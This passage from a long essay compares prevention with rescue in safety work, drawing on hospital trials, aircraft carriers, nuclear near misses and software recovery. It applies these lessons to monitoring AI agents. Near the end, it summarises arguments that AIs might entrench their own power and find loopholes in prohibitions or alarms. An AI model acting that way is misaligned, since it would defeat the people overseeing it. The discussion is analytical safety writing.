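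This is strong evidence against an effect as large as the one in the eight hospitals. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% decrease to a 3% increase, and the interval for complications ran from a 10% decrease to a 3% increase. A smaller benefit is still possible and could matter. If the fall of 0.06 percentage points in the death rate was real, it saved about 64 lives in three months at these hospitals.

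Ontario's patients had less to gain, since 61% of the procedures were day surgery, compared with about 10% in the earlier study, but deaths did not fall significantly among patients who stayed in hospital or had emergency surgery either. How staff used the checklist may matter more. Almost all the large community hospitals reported using it in 99% or 100% of operations. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* describes an editorial in which Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, doubted such figures. A nurse can tick every box without the team having the conversation the checklist is meant to start. Urbach and colleagues point out that the only other studies to find effects as large as the original's had added team training or a wider set of checklists.

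The Ontario study casts doubt on whether requiring a checklist makes staff do more of the things that work. None of these results is evidence against prevention in general. Antibiotics given at the right time, for example, reduce wound infections by 33% to 88% in the studies that Haynes and colleagues cite.

### Emergency teams in Australia

A medical emergency team brings intensive care to the ward. It includes at least one doctor and one nurse from intensive care or the emergency department, and ward staff can call it when a patient is getting worse, before the heart stops. In the Australian trial, MERIT, staff were to call if the patient's pulse was below 40 or above 140, breathing rate was below 5 or above 36 a minute, or systolic blood pressure was under 90, or if the patient suddenly became less conscious or had prolonged seizures. Staff could also call simply because they were seriously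 worried.

In *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*, the MERIT study investigators (2005) randomly assigned 12 of 23 hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team. The other 11 kept only their usual cardiac arrest teams. After four months of training, the investigators counted cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care for six months. At the hospitals with the new teams, 5.31 patients per 1,000 admissions had at least one of these events, compared with 5.86 at the others, a difference well within the range of chance.

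The trial was too imprecise to show that the teams do not work, though people often read it that way. The confidence interval ran from 2.4 fewer events per 1,000 admissions to 1.9 more, so a reduction of 40% was still possible. The 23 hospitals were too few to average out the large differences between them. *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams*, a later analysis by Chen, Flabouris and colleagues (2009), reports that rates in the two months before training ranged from 0.6 to 19.8 events per 1,000 admissions.

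A small effect was also likely because the teams seldom saw the patients they were meant to help. Among patients who met the calling criteria and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%. *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, the protocol of a later trial, reports that fewer than half of the patients urgently admitted to intensive care had met the criteria. Together the two figures imply that the teams saw at most about 15% of these patients in time. Even if the teams had kept all of them out of intensive care, admissions would have fallen by only about 15%. Admissions were about 10% lower at the hospitals with teams (4.19 against 4.68 per 1,000). The calculation is rough, because the protocol gives a much higher figure than the trial report for how often staff sought help once a patient met the criteria.

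The Hospitalist's *The Questionable Benefit of Medical Emergency Teams* reports that about half of the emergency calls at the control hospitals did not involve a cardiac arrest or an unexpected death, so staff there were already using the arrest team to get early help. At the hospitals with the new teams, the share was over 80%. Those hospitals made 8.7 calls per 1,000 admissions and the control hospitals 3.1, so MERIT compared roughly 7 early calls per 1,000 admissions with 1.5. Hospitals that reported fewer cardiac arrests after introducing such a team typically made far more calls, between 26 and 56 per 1,000 admissions, though most of those reports lacked a control group and may exaggerate the benefit.

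In *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events*, Chen, Bellomo and colleagues (2008) used the trial's data to look for a benefit from calling early. They defined an early call as one that did not involve a cardiac arrest or a death. For every 10% increase in the share of calls that were early, hospitals had 2.0 fewer unexpected cardiac arrests and 0.94 fewer unexpected deaths per 10,000 admissions. The hospitals did not have fewer unplanned intensive care admissions or fewer events on the trial's combined measure.

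This is weaker support for early calls than it appears, because the share of early calls is defined partly by the number of arrests. Suppose a hospital makes four early calls and two calls for cardiac arrests, so that 67% of its calls are early. If it has one fewer arrest for an unrelated reason, the share rises to 80% even though nobody called earlier. Hospitals with fewer arrests would therefore tend to have a larger share of early calls even if those calls had no effect.

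Studying the timing of individual calls avoids that problem. Chen, Bellomo and colleagues (2015), in *Delayed emergency team calls and associated hospital mortality*, found that almost a third of 3,135 calls came more than 15 minutes after staff had documented that the patient was unstable. These patients had 1.79 times the odds of death, after adjustment for other differences. Delays were more common at night and among patients over 75. Some of the extra deaths may reflect how ill the patients were. In the terms of the surgical literature, staff in the delayed cases had recognised the danger but had not yet reported it to anyone who could act.

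The 2009 analysis suggested that the teams helped most at the hospitals with the highest starting rates. At hospitals with teams, each additional event per 1,000 admissions before the trial was associated with a further reduction of 0.59 afterwards. The rate at one of these hospitals fell from 15.4 to 5.9, while the rate at a control hospital rose from 14.4 to 15.0. But a hospital that has an unusually bad two months will usually improve without any help, and for cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths, the control hospitals with the worst starting rates improved just as sharply. When the researchers divided hospitals into those above and below the median, they found no clear benefit from the teams in the worse half.

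Hospital staff evidently thought the teams were worth having. *Introduction of Medical Emergency Teams in Australia and New Zealand* reports that all 12 hospitals still had a team in 2007 and that five of the 11 control hospitals had introduced one by 2005.

### Daily checks after pancreatic surgery

Removing part of the pancreas is among the riskier planned operations. The most common serious complication is a fistula, a leak of pancreatic juice into the abdomen. The fluid can erode blood vessels and cause bleeding, or lead to sepsis, organ failure and death. A patient may seem fairly well until shortly before any of this happens, although a scan would already show the leak.

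The Dutch trial, known as PORSCH, covered every patient who had this surgery in the Netherlands between January 2018 and November 2019. All 17 centres began with usual care and switched to a fixed procedure one after another, in random order (Smits, Henry and colleagues, 2022, *Algorithm-based care versus usual care for the early recognition and management*). This stepped-wedge design lets researchers compare centres that have switched with those that have not, while allowing for changes over time. One centre stopped doing the surgery before its turn to switch.

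From the third to the fourteenth day after the operation, staff entered each patient's measurements into a smartphone app every day. These included temperature, pulse, breathing rate, white blood cells, C-reactive protein (a sign of inflammation in the blood) and the fluid coming from the abdominal drain. A pancreatic surgeon also examined the patient. The app then gave advice in three steps:

1. It recommended a CT scan if the measurements crossed set limits. One was a temperature above 38.5°C. Another was a C-reactive protein level above 100 mg/L that had fallen by less than 10% in a day, so a patient could qualify just by failing to improve. The surgeon could also order a scan on clinical judgement.
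2. A radiologist checked the scan against a list of signs of a leak. If fluid had collected and the existing drain was not removing it, a specialist inserted another through the skin, guided by imaging, and the patient received antibiotics. This avoided a second operation where possible.
3. The app recommended removing a drain once it produced less than 200 ml of clear fluid a day, with little pancreatic enzyme in it, and the patient had not needed a scan in the past 24 hours. Leaving a drain in longer than necessary risks infection.

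Under the trial's protocol, *Care after pancreatic resection according to an algorithm for early detection* (Smits, Henry and colleagues, 2020), staff were to repeat a scan if the patient had not improved 48 hours after it. If nobody had filled in the app by early afternoon, the coordinators contacted the hospital while there was still time to scan and drain the patient that day. Doctors unsure about a drain could consult a national panel of specialists at any hour and expect advice within 12 hours.

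The next table gives the results for 885 patients who had usual care and 863 who had the new procedure. The risk ratios are adjusted for the centre, the date and differences between patients.

| | Usual care | Daily checks | Adjusted risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ failure, bleeding or death | 14.0% | 8.5% | 0.48 |
| Organ failure | 10.4% | 4.5% | 0.35 |
| Bleeding that needed an intervention | 5.8% | 5.4% | 0.65 |
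| Death within 90 days | 5.0% | 2.7% | 0.42 |

Most of the improvement came from less organ failure. Bleeding barely changed in the raw figures, and the adjusted reduction was only just statistically significant. The reduction in deaths is large but imprecise, because it is based on 44 deaths against 23, and the confidence interval runs from 8% to 81%. Doctors knew which kind of care each patient was getting, but the committee that judged the main outcomes did not.

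The deaths can be split in the same way as those at the American hospitals. Major complications affected 33% of patients before the change and 35% after it, while failure to rescue fell from 15% to 8%. The whole reduction in deaths therefore came from rescue. The trial randomized the order of the change, whereas Ghaferi and colleagues could only infer something similar from differences between hospitals.

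The recorded fistula rate rose from 21% to 28%, partly because a leak counts as clinically important once someone treats it, and the procedure called for early treatment. The extra mild cases make the failure-to-rescue rate look slightly better, but deaths per patient also fell by 46%, nearly as much as that rate did.

The benefit was about the same at centres that did many of these operations and at those that did fewer, so the daily checks helped even experienced centres. The programme did not raise hospital costs, because fewer patients needed another operation or intensive care. Costs averaged €23,202 per patient with the programme and €23,450 without it.

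In April 2026, Schouten, Prinsze and colleagues reported survival among the 1,090 trial patients with one of four cancers in *Long-term oncological outcomes following algorithm-based care versus usual care*. Median survival was 24 months with usual care and 26 months with the daily checks. After adjustment only for date and hospital, the death rate over the follow-up was 15% lower with the daily checks, a difference that chance could explain. After adjustment for age, the state of the tumour and other factors, it was 24% lower, which was statistically significant. On the adjusted figures, patients in the daily-check group lived an average of 2.1 months longer over the first three years, with a confidence interval from 0.6 to 3.7 months.

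The researchers planned this analysis after the trial, and its result depends on the adjustment, so it is much weaker evidence than the fall in early deaths. The size of the gain is also hard to explain. Preventing about three early deaths per 100 patients could add at most about one month to average survival over three years. Greater use of chemotherapy does not seem to account for the rest. Complications can leave patients too weak for chemotherapy, but among patients with the most common cancer in the trial, 52% had it with the new procedure and 58% without. If the true gain is at the lower end of the interval, the prevented deaths alone could explain it.

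### Why the two rescue trials differed

The designs of the two programmes suggest why their results were so different.

| | MERIT | PORSCH |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Everyone on general wards | Everyone who had pancreatic surgery |
| How common the problem was | About 6 events per 1,000 admissions | Major complications in a third of patients |
| When staff looked | During ordinary ward care | Every day from day 3 to day 14 |
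| Typical trigger | Pulse above 140 | Temperature above 38.5°C |
| What followed | A team came and decided what to do | A scan, then a drain and antibiotics if needed |
| How often staff acted on the trigger | 30% of patients who later went to intensive care | 75% of recommended scans |

MERIT mainly added people who could respond. Even an excellent team could achieve little unless a nurse noticed the abnormal pulse and decided that it justified calling a doctor from another department. PORSCH made detection a daily task with a deadline and specified in advance which measurements called for a scan. Staff could notice a missed check as easily as an abnormal result, and somebody phoned if the check had not been done.

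The compliance figures support this reading. PORSCH recorded every recommendation and how doctors responded. The doctors entered data on 94% of patient-days, carried out 75% of the recommended scans and followed 70% of the antibiotic recommendations. Ontario's hospitals reported almost perfect use of their checklists, but their outcomes improved little. Evidently, a procedure can save lives even when staff follow it only three times in four, provided that following it changes what happens to the patient.

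But neither trial isolated the effect of scheduled detection. PORSCH also changed the treatment. The protocol cites an earlier Dutch comparison of patients with a leak, in which 36% of those who had a second operation died, compared with 14% of those treated with a drain. During the trial, second operations fell from 8% of patients to 5%, so part of the gain probably came from better reversal. The first scan came two days earlier, but the first drain only one day earlier, on day 8 instead of day 9. Having a pancreatic surgeon examine every patient daily may also have helped, regardless of the app.

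### False alarms

Checking everyone more often and setting lower thresholds also produces more alarms for patients who are not in danger. Under the new Dutch procedure, 65% of patients had a CT scan but only 29% had a drain inserted through the skin. Compared with usual care, the centres did about 43 more scans per 100 patients and had 2.3 fewer deaths, or roughly 19 extra scans for each death avoided. The extra scans are worthwhile for the patients, but doctors still skipped a quarter of those recommended. Smits and colleagues note that scanning a patient who shows no sign of illness goes against a clinician's instincts.

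The same method would be much harder to use on an ordinary ward because fewer patients there deteriorate. Suppose early-warning software, which calculates each patient's risk from their records, flags 80% of the patients who will deteriorate and 5% of those who won't. Among 1,000 pancreatic patients, 330 of whom develop a major complication, it would raise 264 correct alarms and about 34 false ones. Among 1,000 patients on a general ward, six of whom deteriorate, the same software would raise about five correct alarms and 50 false ones, so only one alarm in eleven would be real.

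People who get many false alarms start to ignore alarms (alarm fatigue). If nurses on the general ward answered only half of the alarms, detection would fall from 80% to 40%, and the rescue rate could not exceed 40%. Stricter limits reduce false alarms but miss more patients or catch them later. MERIT's limits were strict, and fewer than half of the patients who needed urgent intensive care met them. The *EPOCH* protocol notes that nobody knows how many patients met the criteria and came to no harm, so the trial cannot show how many false alarms even these limits would have caused.

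Automation could help most with late calls. In almost a third of MERIT's emergency calls, the evidence that a call was needed had been in the patient's record for more than 15 minutes, and software could have paged the team at once. The software would not have helped patients whose measurements nobody had taken, and it would have worked only if staff still trusted its pages.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI operator, and better prevention makes a larger share of the alarms false. If the shop's agent gets 2% of its tasks wrong and the monitor is as accurate as the imaginary hospital software, about one alarm in four would be real. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.2%, only about one in 32 would be. The engineer on call would see almost as many alarms as before, nearly all of them false, and would be more likely to dismiss a real one.

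PORSCH reduced the harm from false alarms by making the first response a test. A high temperature led to a scan, and doctors placed a drain only if the scan showed a leak. The shop could likewise pause the agent and recount the orders whenever the total drops sharply, and restore the snapshot only if the recount confirms the loss. A false alarm would then cause a few minutes' delay rather than a needless restore that erases genuine orders.

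## Aircraft carriers and other organisations that rarely have accidents

Surgical complications are common enough to study in trials. Major accidents on aircraft carriers or at nuclear plants are too rare for that, so researchers have mostly observed how organisations with good safety records work. In 1984, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that do hazardous work every day but have few accidents. These are now called high-reliability organisations, and the best-known example is the US Navy's aircraft carrier.

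### On the flight deck

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes conditions on aircraft carriers that should lead to many accidents. Much of the crew is young and inexperienced, and almost all of it changes every forty months. The crew handles eight to ten thousand landings in a deployment of six to eight months.

A landing jet hooks a cable on the deck, and machinery below absorbs the pull. Separate teams in different compartments must set four of these machines by hand for each aircraft's weight. A machine set for too heavy an aircraft can tear the hook out, and one set for too light an aircraft can let the jet roll off the end of the deck. People at two other stations repeat the settings, and up to a dozen more may be listening on the same channel. Experienced listeners do not follow every word, but they react at once to anything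 that departs from the routine.

An aircraft carrier has a steep hierarchy, but events on deck move too fast for sailors to go through the chain of command. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations if they see a danger. Superiors may later criticise the decision, but they will not punish the sailor for a mistaken one. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, adds that routine decisions follow rank, but in emergencies and busy periods the people with the relevant expertise decide.

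Carriers also keep spare capacity. Some units normally work below their limit so that they can take over if another fails, and most officers can do several jobs besides their own. Crews train continuously. When the Navy shortened one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and the researchers saw the risks rise.

Experienced deck chiefs guessed that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years. From this, Rochlin and colleagues estimated about one uncorrected, serious error per million settings. At that rate, a ship has better than a one-in-three chance of making a million settings without losing an aircraft, as the USS Enterprise did.

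The one-in-a-million figure is the rate of errors that nobody corrected in time, p × (1 − r). The crew might have set a machine wrongly once in 1,000 times and caught 999 of every 1,000 mistakes, or erred once in 100,000 times and caught nine in ten. The Navy did not record the corrected errors, so nobody can tell from this case, the most famous in the literature, whether prevention or rescue contributed more to the low rate.

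### Five principles

*Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2007) summarises the findings on such organisations in five principles. The table sorts them by their likely effects on the two rates.

| Principle | What people do | Error rate | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Report small lapses and near misses, and look for causes | Lowers it | Raises it, because a small lapse counts as a warning |
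| Reluctance to simplify | Question the first diagnosis and seek out other views | Lowers it when plans improve | Raises it when diagnoses improve |
| Sensitivity to operations | Watch the work as it happens | Little effect | Raises detection |
| Commitment to resilience | Train widely, rehearse and keep spare people | Lowers it through training | Raises reversal |
| Deference to expertise | Let whoever knows most decide, whatever their rank | Lowers it somewhat | Raises it, mainly through a faster response |

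Weick and Sutcliffe sort them differently, with the first three serving mainly to anticipate problems and the last two to contain them. But much of what they call anticipation is early detection of something that has already gone wrong. In one of their examples, debris struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia 82 seconds after launch, and NASA's managers classed the event as almost familiar. The wing was already damaged, so a better diagnosis could only have helped with a rescue. Weick and Sutcliffe themselves write that these organisations are distinctive because "errors don't disable" them.

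Their main case is the Cerro Grande fire in New Mexico. In May 2000, a crew set out to burn 300 acres there to remove fuel that could feed a larger fire. The man in charge had rated the difficulty of the burn on the wrong scale, which someone had posted online by mistake. The right scale would have required more people and a more qualified leader.

That was an error of prevention, but a rescue was still possible. At 3 a.m. he asked for twenty fresh firefighters, and the dispatcher said he would have to wait for a supervisor who came in at seven. Later that morning, the dispatch office said it could release a crew only once the fire had escaped, although he wanted the crew to prevent an escape. The firefighters arrived at 11 a.m., and the fire escaped two hours later. High winds on the Sunday drove it into Los Alamos, where it destroyed 235 homes. He had detected the problem ten hours before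 the fire escaped, but he had no authority to call in the people who might have reversed it.

### Wildavsky's case for resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky developed the preference for recovery into a general theory in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which tries to stop dangers before they do harm, with resilience. He had defined resilience in an earlier letter, *Trial Without Error* (1979), as the capacity to overcome unexpected difficulties after they occur.

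He argued that people can imagine far more dangers than actually happen. A society that guards against all of them will spend heavily on the wrong ones and have less left to respond to the one nobody foresaw. It will also learn less, because people find out how things fail by trying them. Short (1990), reviewing the book in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, describes a further premise, that the same acts bring both safety and harm, so precautions create dangers of their own. The Cerro Grande fire that burned Los Alamos, for example, began as a safety measure.

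Wildavsky preferred anticipation when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. Antibiotics before surgery meet both conditions. When only one condition holds, he favoured more resilience and less anticipation. In the 1979 letter, he accepted that leaving everything to resilience would overload the capacity to respond, and he proposed guarding only against the most likely or most dangerous possibilities.

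Short thinks Wildavsky goes too far. Wildavsky reasoned that if society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep arriving, whatever brings those hazards must do more good than harm. Short replies that some of this safety came from governments monitoring public health, which is a form of anticipation. He also objects that the people harmed by a trial may not be the ones who benefit from it.

More seriously for the choice between prevention and rescue, Wildavsky's two conditions cover what people know about a danger but not whether its harm can be undone. His test favours resilience when nobody can predict a danger, but resilience does not help if the harm is also irreversible. His advice to sample the unknown in small doses suits such cases better because it limits the loss. AEI's *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024) applies his theory to AI regulation but does not address this gap.

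### Systems that outrun their rescuers

The sociologist Charles Perrow had already made the opposing case in *Normal Accidents* (1984), prompted by the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. According to *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011), he argued that a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have an accident that nobody can prevent or stop in time. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways operators cannot foresee or quickly understand, and tight coupling means that a change in one part spreads rapidly to others.

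In the loss formula, complexity lowers detection and tight coupling lowers reversal. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add complexity. Engineers had installed a piece of zirconium in the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature. In 1966, it broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build complex, tightly coupled systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

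Dulac and colleagues argue that carriers and air traffic control only look like counterexamples, because neither is tightly coupled. Controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. In peacetime, a carrier can delay or divert its flights. Rochlin and colleagues, however, saw tight coupling and severe time pressure on carrier decks. Both descriptions can be right, since a landing allows only seconds for a decision but the next aircraft can usually wait.

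That slack makes the sailor's right to stop everything useful, because stopping is safe only if the aircraft in the air have enough fuel and somewhere to go. An AI agent may have no equally safe way to stop. If an engineer halts it halfway through moving money between two accounts, the accounts may be in a worse state than if it had finished.

Engineers can create slack, as they did with the angled flight deck. On the old straight deck, a jet that missed the cables ran into a barrier or the aircraft parked ahead, whereas on an angled deck the pilot can take off and try again. Flight Safety Australia reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. Those figures aren't adjusted for how much the Navy flew, but better decks and landing aids probably deserve a good part of the credit that often goes to the crews' habits.

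Dulac and colleagues find Perrow too pessimistic because he considered only redundancy as a remedy, when engineers can also remove hazards, simplify designs and loosen coupling. They add that a ship's designers can provide lifeboats without predicting every way it might sink. This is an advantage of rescue over prevention, as long as the ship sinks slowly enough for people to reach the boats.

### Sagan's nuclear near misses

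The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The US nuclear forces were a hard test for Perrow's theory because they had discipline, money and strong reasons to be careful, and had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. According to Robertson's review, Sagan examined the Cuban missile crisis, the early-warning system and the crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule in Greenland.

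Much went wrong in the US nuclear forces during the Cold War. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force went ahead with a test flight of an Atlas missile over the Pacific because it was already scheduled (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). In 1961, the Strategic Air Command lost all its lines to the warning centre at once, which could have meant an attack, and bomber crews started their engines. The lines were supposed to be independent, but all of them ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated (Nuclear Age Peace Foundation).

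The crew of a bomber circling near Thule radioed the warning station there and confirmed that nothing had happened. The rescue worked through a channel that really was independent. But the safeguard was also dangerous. The B-52 that crashed near Thule in 1968 was on the same kind of watch, carrying four hydrogen bombs.

*On the Brink*, in The American Scholar, argues that each added precaution also gives operators false confidence. Its example is from 2007, when crews mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber.

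Sagan largely agreed with Perrow and was in some ways more pessimistic. Lecture slides from UNESP, a Brazilian university, list his reasons as the dark side of discipline, conflicts of interest, obstacles to learning and the difficulty of measuring safety. He did not blame incompetence. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes him as writing that the forces did worse than people knew but better than anyone should have expected.

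Someone who believes organisations can be highly reliable can read the same near misses as successful rescues. That reading depends on whether a planned safeguard or a coincidence prevented the accident each time, which can't be determined from the record of outcomes. Eighty years without an accidental nuclear explosion is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly risk as high as 3.7%, or one explosion every 27 years on average.

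### Organisations chosen for their success

Most of this research lacks a comparison group, a basic flaw that Roberts, one of its founders, acknowledges. Researchers usually pick organisations that they think are, or ought to be, highly reliable, and then look for what these have in common. They therefore cannot know whether organisations with many accidents also hold drills, cross-check decisions and defer to experts, in which case these habits would not explain why the chosen organisations have so few accidents.

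Dulac and colleagues quote an early definition of a high-reliability organisation, under which an organisation qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. They object that almost any hazardous organisation still in business would qualify, and that the accident rate for carrier landings is fairly high compared with many other risky activities.

The Enterprise ran aground on a rock off San Diego while the researchers were studying it, possibly in part because the Navy had combined two exercises into one. The accident happened in navigation, and Rochlin and colleagues note that the navigation bridge worked under more formal rules than the flight deck. Roberts thought the bridge would benefit from the deck's rule that anyone may call a halt. One grounding proves little, but the field needs more contrasts like this. The randomised trial of hospital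 emergency teams was imprecise, but it was a better test of rescue than any number of visits to successful ships.

### Rescuers who get no practice

When an organisation makes failures rare, its rescuers lose practice. Tokareva and Romano suspect that this happens in hospitals with few complications. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about people who supervise automatic industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, and then leave a person to take over when the automation fails. That person needs more skill than before, because the remaining failures are unusual, but rarely gets to use it. People also cannot stay alert for long while watching a machine that almost never goes wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest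 investment in training.

Suppose the shop's agent does 1,000 tasks a month and four engineers share the rescues. At an error rate of 2%, each engineer handles five real failures a month. At 0.2%, each handles one every two months, and at 0.02%, one every twenty months. If an engineer needs to restore a table once a month to stay competent, drills have to supply six restores a year per engineer in the second case and about eleven in the third. Even with no real failures, twelve a year would be enough, so the shop can budget for drills as errors fall instead of tolerating errors to keep its engineers in practice.

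Aircraft carrier crews change so often that someone is always learning. Rochlin and colleagues credit this turnover with keeping people from becoming complacent, though it also means the ship loses experienced people.

Drills have limits. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault nobody has thought of. Weick and Sutcliffe warn that people with a prepared response are tempted to make the problem fit the plan. An engineer who has only ever practised restoring deleted tables may restore a table by reflex when the fault is a wrong price that has been spreading for a week.

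### High-reliability methods for AI developers

*High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (Arnold, 2022), a forum post based on about ten hours of reading, asks which of these lessons an AI company could use. Arnold expects tracking failures, auditing current practice and resisting simple explanations to carry over. He is less sure about deferring to experts, because the people best at designing AI may not be the most alert to its dangers. His main doubt is about feedback, because a research team may not learn of a mistake for a long time, while a deck crew repeats the same task and soon finds out. He suspects the teams that design new aircraft would be a better model.

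This doubt applies to research more than to deployment. A company whose agents take thousands of similar actions a day can watch, drill and correct much as a carrier does. Arnold also mentions a report that serious safety events fell to zero over nine years in hospitals that adopted high-reliability principles. He finds that hard to believe, with good reason, because the count depended on staff reporting events and managers classifying them.

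Byrnes considers the engineering side in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* He is an AI safety researcher who used to work at a firm that built parts for missiles and space probes. Engineers there knew exactly what a device had to do and under what conditions. They had models that predicted its performance from its components, and they tested the device both to see whether it passed and to compare measurements with the predictions. A sensor package that colleagues built for a solar probe worked the first time the probe entered the sun's corona.

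Byrnes was answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had urged safety researchers to write detailed specifications with error tolerances. Byrnes doubts that anyone could do this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, because an AGI that founded and ran a company would be valuable for doing things nobody had thought of. For example, nobody could have told Jeff Bezos in 1994 how to run a cloud computing business, because none existed.

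He still thinks developers need these methods. He argues that developers will not get a second attempt once AIs have a chance to entrench their own power, and that only this kind of engineering offers much hope of succeeding on the first. He thinks a specification would have to cover an AI's motives rather than its individual actions, and he does not know how to write one.

One reader broadly agreed, but thought the argument might seem counterintuitive because companies already write long specifications for current models. Another was less persuaded and proposed aiming for 99.99% reliability on narrow tasks. Byrnes compared that to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. Whether the narrow approach works depends on how far the conditions of use differ from those of the test. For an office agent with limited permissions, the difference may be small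 enough.

Rescue also needs a specification, but a much shorter one. The shop can set an alarm for vanishing orders without defining good database maintenance. A reader, drawing on Leveson's methods for preventing industrial accidents, similarly suggested specifying the outcomes to avoid and the conditions in which they could happen. Byrnes had already argued in the post that a capable AI would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions. His objection is strong if the AI is looking for a way round the alarm, but weak if it has made a mistake.

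Another reader was hopeful that if 99.9% of the AIs in a data centre behave well, handling the rest becomes the familiar problem of building a reliable whole from unreliable parts. If three AIs fail independently, each once in 1,000 decisions, all three would fail on the same decision only once in a billion. But copies of one model share weaknesses, like the telephone lines that ran through Colorado. If one input in 10,000 misleads every copy, the failure rate cannot drop below one in 10,000, however many copies take part. A check that doesn't use the model, such as a simple count of the orders, would help more than another copy.

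## Online services, from server crashes to withdrawn AI models

A company that runs a website can log every outage to the second, whereas the US Navy kept no record of the wrong settings that its carrier crews corrected in time. The company also usually knows what it changed just before an outage, can often go back to the previous version within minutes, and has enough failures to learn from. This may be why software operations became the engineering field that most openly chose recovery as its target.

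### Recovery-Oriented Computing

Researchers at Berkeley and Stanford ran the Recovery-Oriented Computing project from 2001 to 2006. In *Embracing Failure*, Brown and Patterson (2001) argued that because hardware, software and people will inevitably fail, designers of Internet services should emphasise recovery and repair. A year later, in *Recovery Oriented Computing*, Patterson, Brown and colleagues complained that computers had become about ten thousand times faster since 1982 but still crashed and froze constantly.

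Their argument uses a standard formula for availability, the share of the time that a service works:

**availability = mean time to failure / (mean time to failure + mean time to repair)**

Suppose a service runs for 1,000 hours on average before it fails, and each repair takes ten hours. Its availability is 1,000/1,010, or 99.0%, which means about 87 hours of downtime a year. If engineers cut the repair time to one hour, availability rises to 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. If they instead make failures ten times rarer, it rises to 10,000/10,010, which is exactly the same. Either way, downtime falls to less than nine hours a year.

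This loss formula applies when someone eventually repairs every outage and harm builds up evenly until then. Both improvements count equally in it, so the case for recovery needs further reasons, and Fox gives several in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing*. More than half of outages came from operator mistakes, which better hardware does not prevent. Repair time is also much easier to check. Few customers own enough disks to test a manufacturer's claim that its disks run for 120 years before failing, but anyone can crash a system on purpose and time the recovery.

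Fox's other example is eBay, which was down for 280 minutes in April 2002. Six minutes of downtime a week would have given it roughly the same availability over a year, but probably wouldn't have made headlines. *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots* (Candea, Cutler and Fox, 2004) cites a study in which users thought sites with frequent short outages were more available than sites with rare long ones, even when the total downtime was equal. This preference depends on how much harm each outage does. If a program loses an hour of unsaved work at every crash, ten short outages do more damage than one long one.

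The project's preferred remedy was the restart. Candea and colleagues cite estimates that application failures and hardware faults cause 60% of unplanned downtime in businesses, and that 80% of these faults are temporary, so restarts could deal with almost half of the downtime. Their software restarts the smallest part that seems to have failed, then larger parts if the fault persists, until the system works or a person has to step in. On a satellite ground station, this made recovery three to four times faster. The group also built an undo function for a mail server that let administrators reverse mistakes that would otherwise have destroyed data.

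Candea and colleagues did not want engineers to debug less, and they were careful about where the method applies. Internet services handle huge numbers of short requests, so a restart loses very little work. Restarting an AI agent six hours into a task can lose more. Patterson (2002) adds in *An Introduction to Dependability* that the formula counts a service as either working or interrupted, which leaves out a service that is running badly. This omission matters a great deal for AI models, which can give bad answers for weeks while remaining fully available.

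### Staged releases and error budgets

Most changes to an online service are new versions of its software, so operators have built much of their rescue capacity into the release process. A staged release first sends the new version to a small group of users or servers, known as a canary group. If the group has no more errors than everyone else, the operator extends the release to 10% of users, then half, then all. Monitoring software can restore the old version automatically when errors pass a set limit. Very high availability requires automation. The highest availability reached in practice, 99.999%, allows about five minutes of downtime a year, and Fox points out in *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)* that a service cannot achieve it if people must take part in every decision.

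In a staged release, the harm from a fault is proportional to the share of users exposed. A fault that reaches 1% of users for an hour does a hundredth of the damage it would do if it reached all of them. But a small group also produces less evidence. If a fault breaks one request in 10,000 and that 1%, the canary group, makes 10,000 requests an hour, the operator will see about one failure an hour, which is easy to dismiss. The full service would produce about a hundred.

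An error budget is the amount of failure a service is allowed. A service that promises 99.9% availability can be down for about 43 minutes in thirty days. Developers may release new features until those minutes are used up, and then they stop and work on reliability. If each bad release causes ten minutes of downtime, the team can have four a month and stay within the budget, or 43 if automatic rollback cuts the downtime to one minute.

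If a team uses its whole error budget, better rescue lets it release faster but doesn't reduce its users' downtime. That trade-off is sensible for a photo-sharing site, but a developer who wants rescue to make AI safer would have to shrink the budget as recovery improves.

Software teams seem to make this trade. DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams every year, found both better performance and greater instability where developers had a good internal platform. DORA interprets this as "a form of risk compensation", because the platform makes recovery fast and easy. Ehrlich and Becker's theory predicts something similar when insurance makes a loss less costly.

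### Failed changes and recovery times

DORA's 2024 report was the last to sort teams into performance tiers.

| Tier | Share of teams | Changes that failed | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
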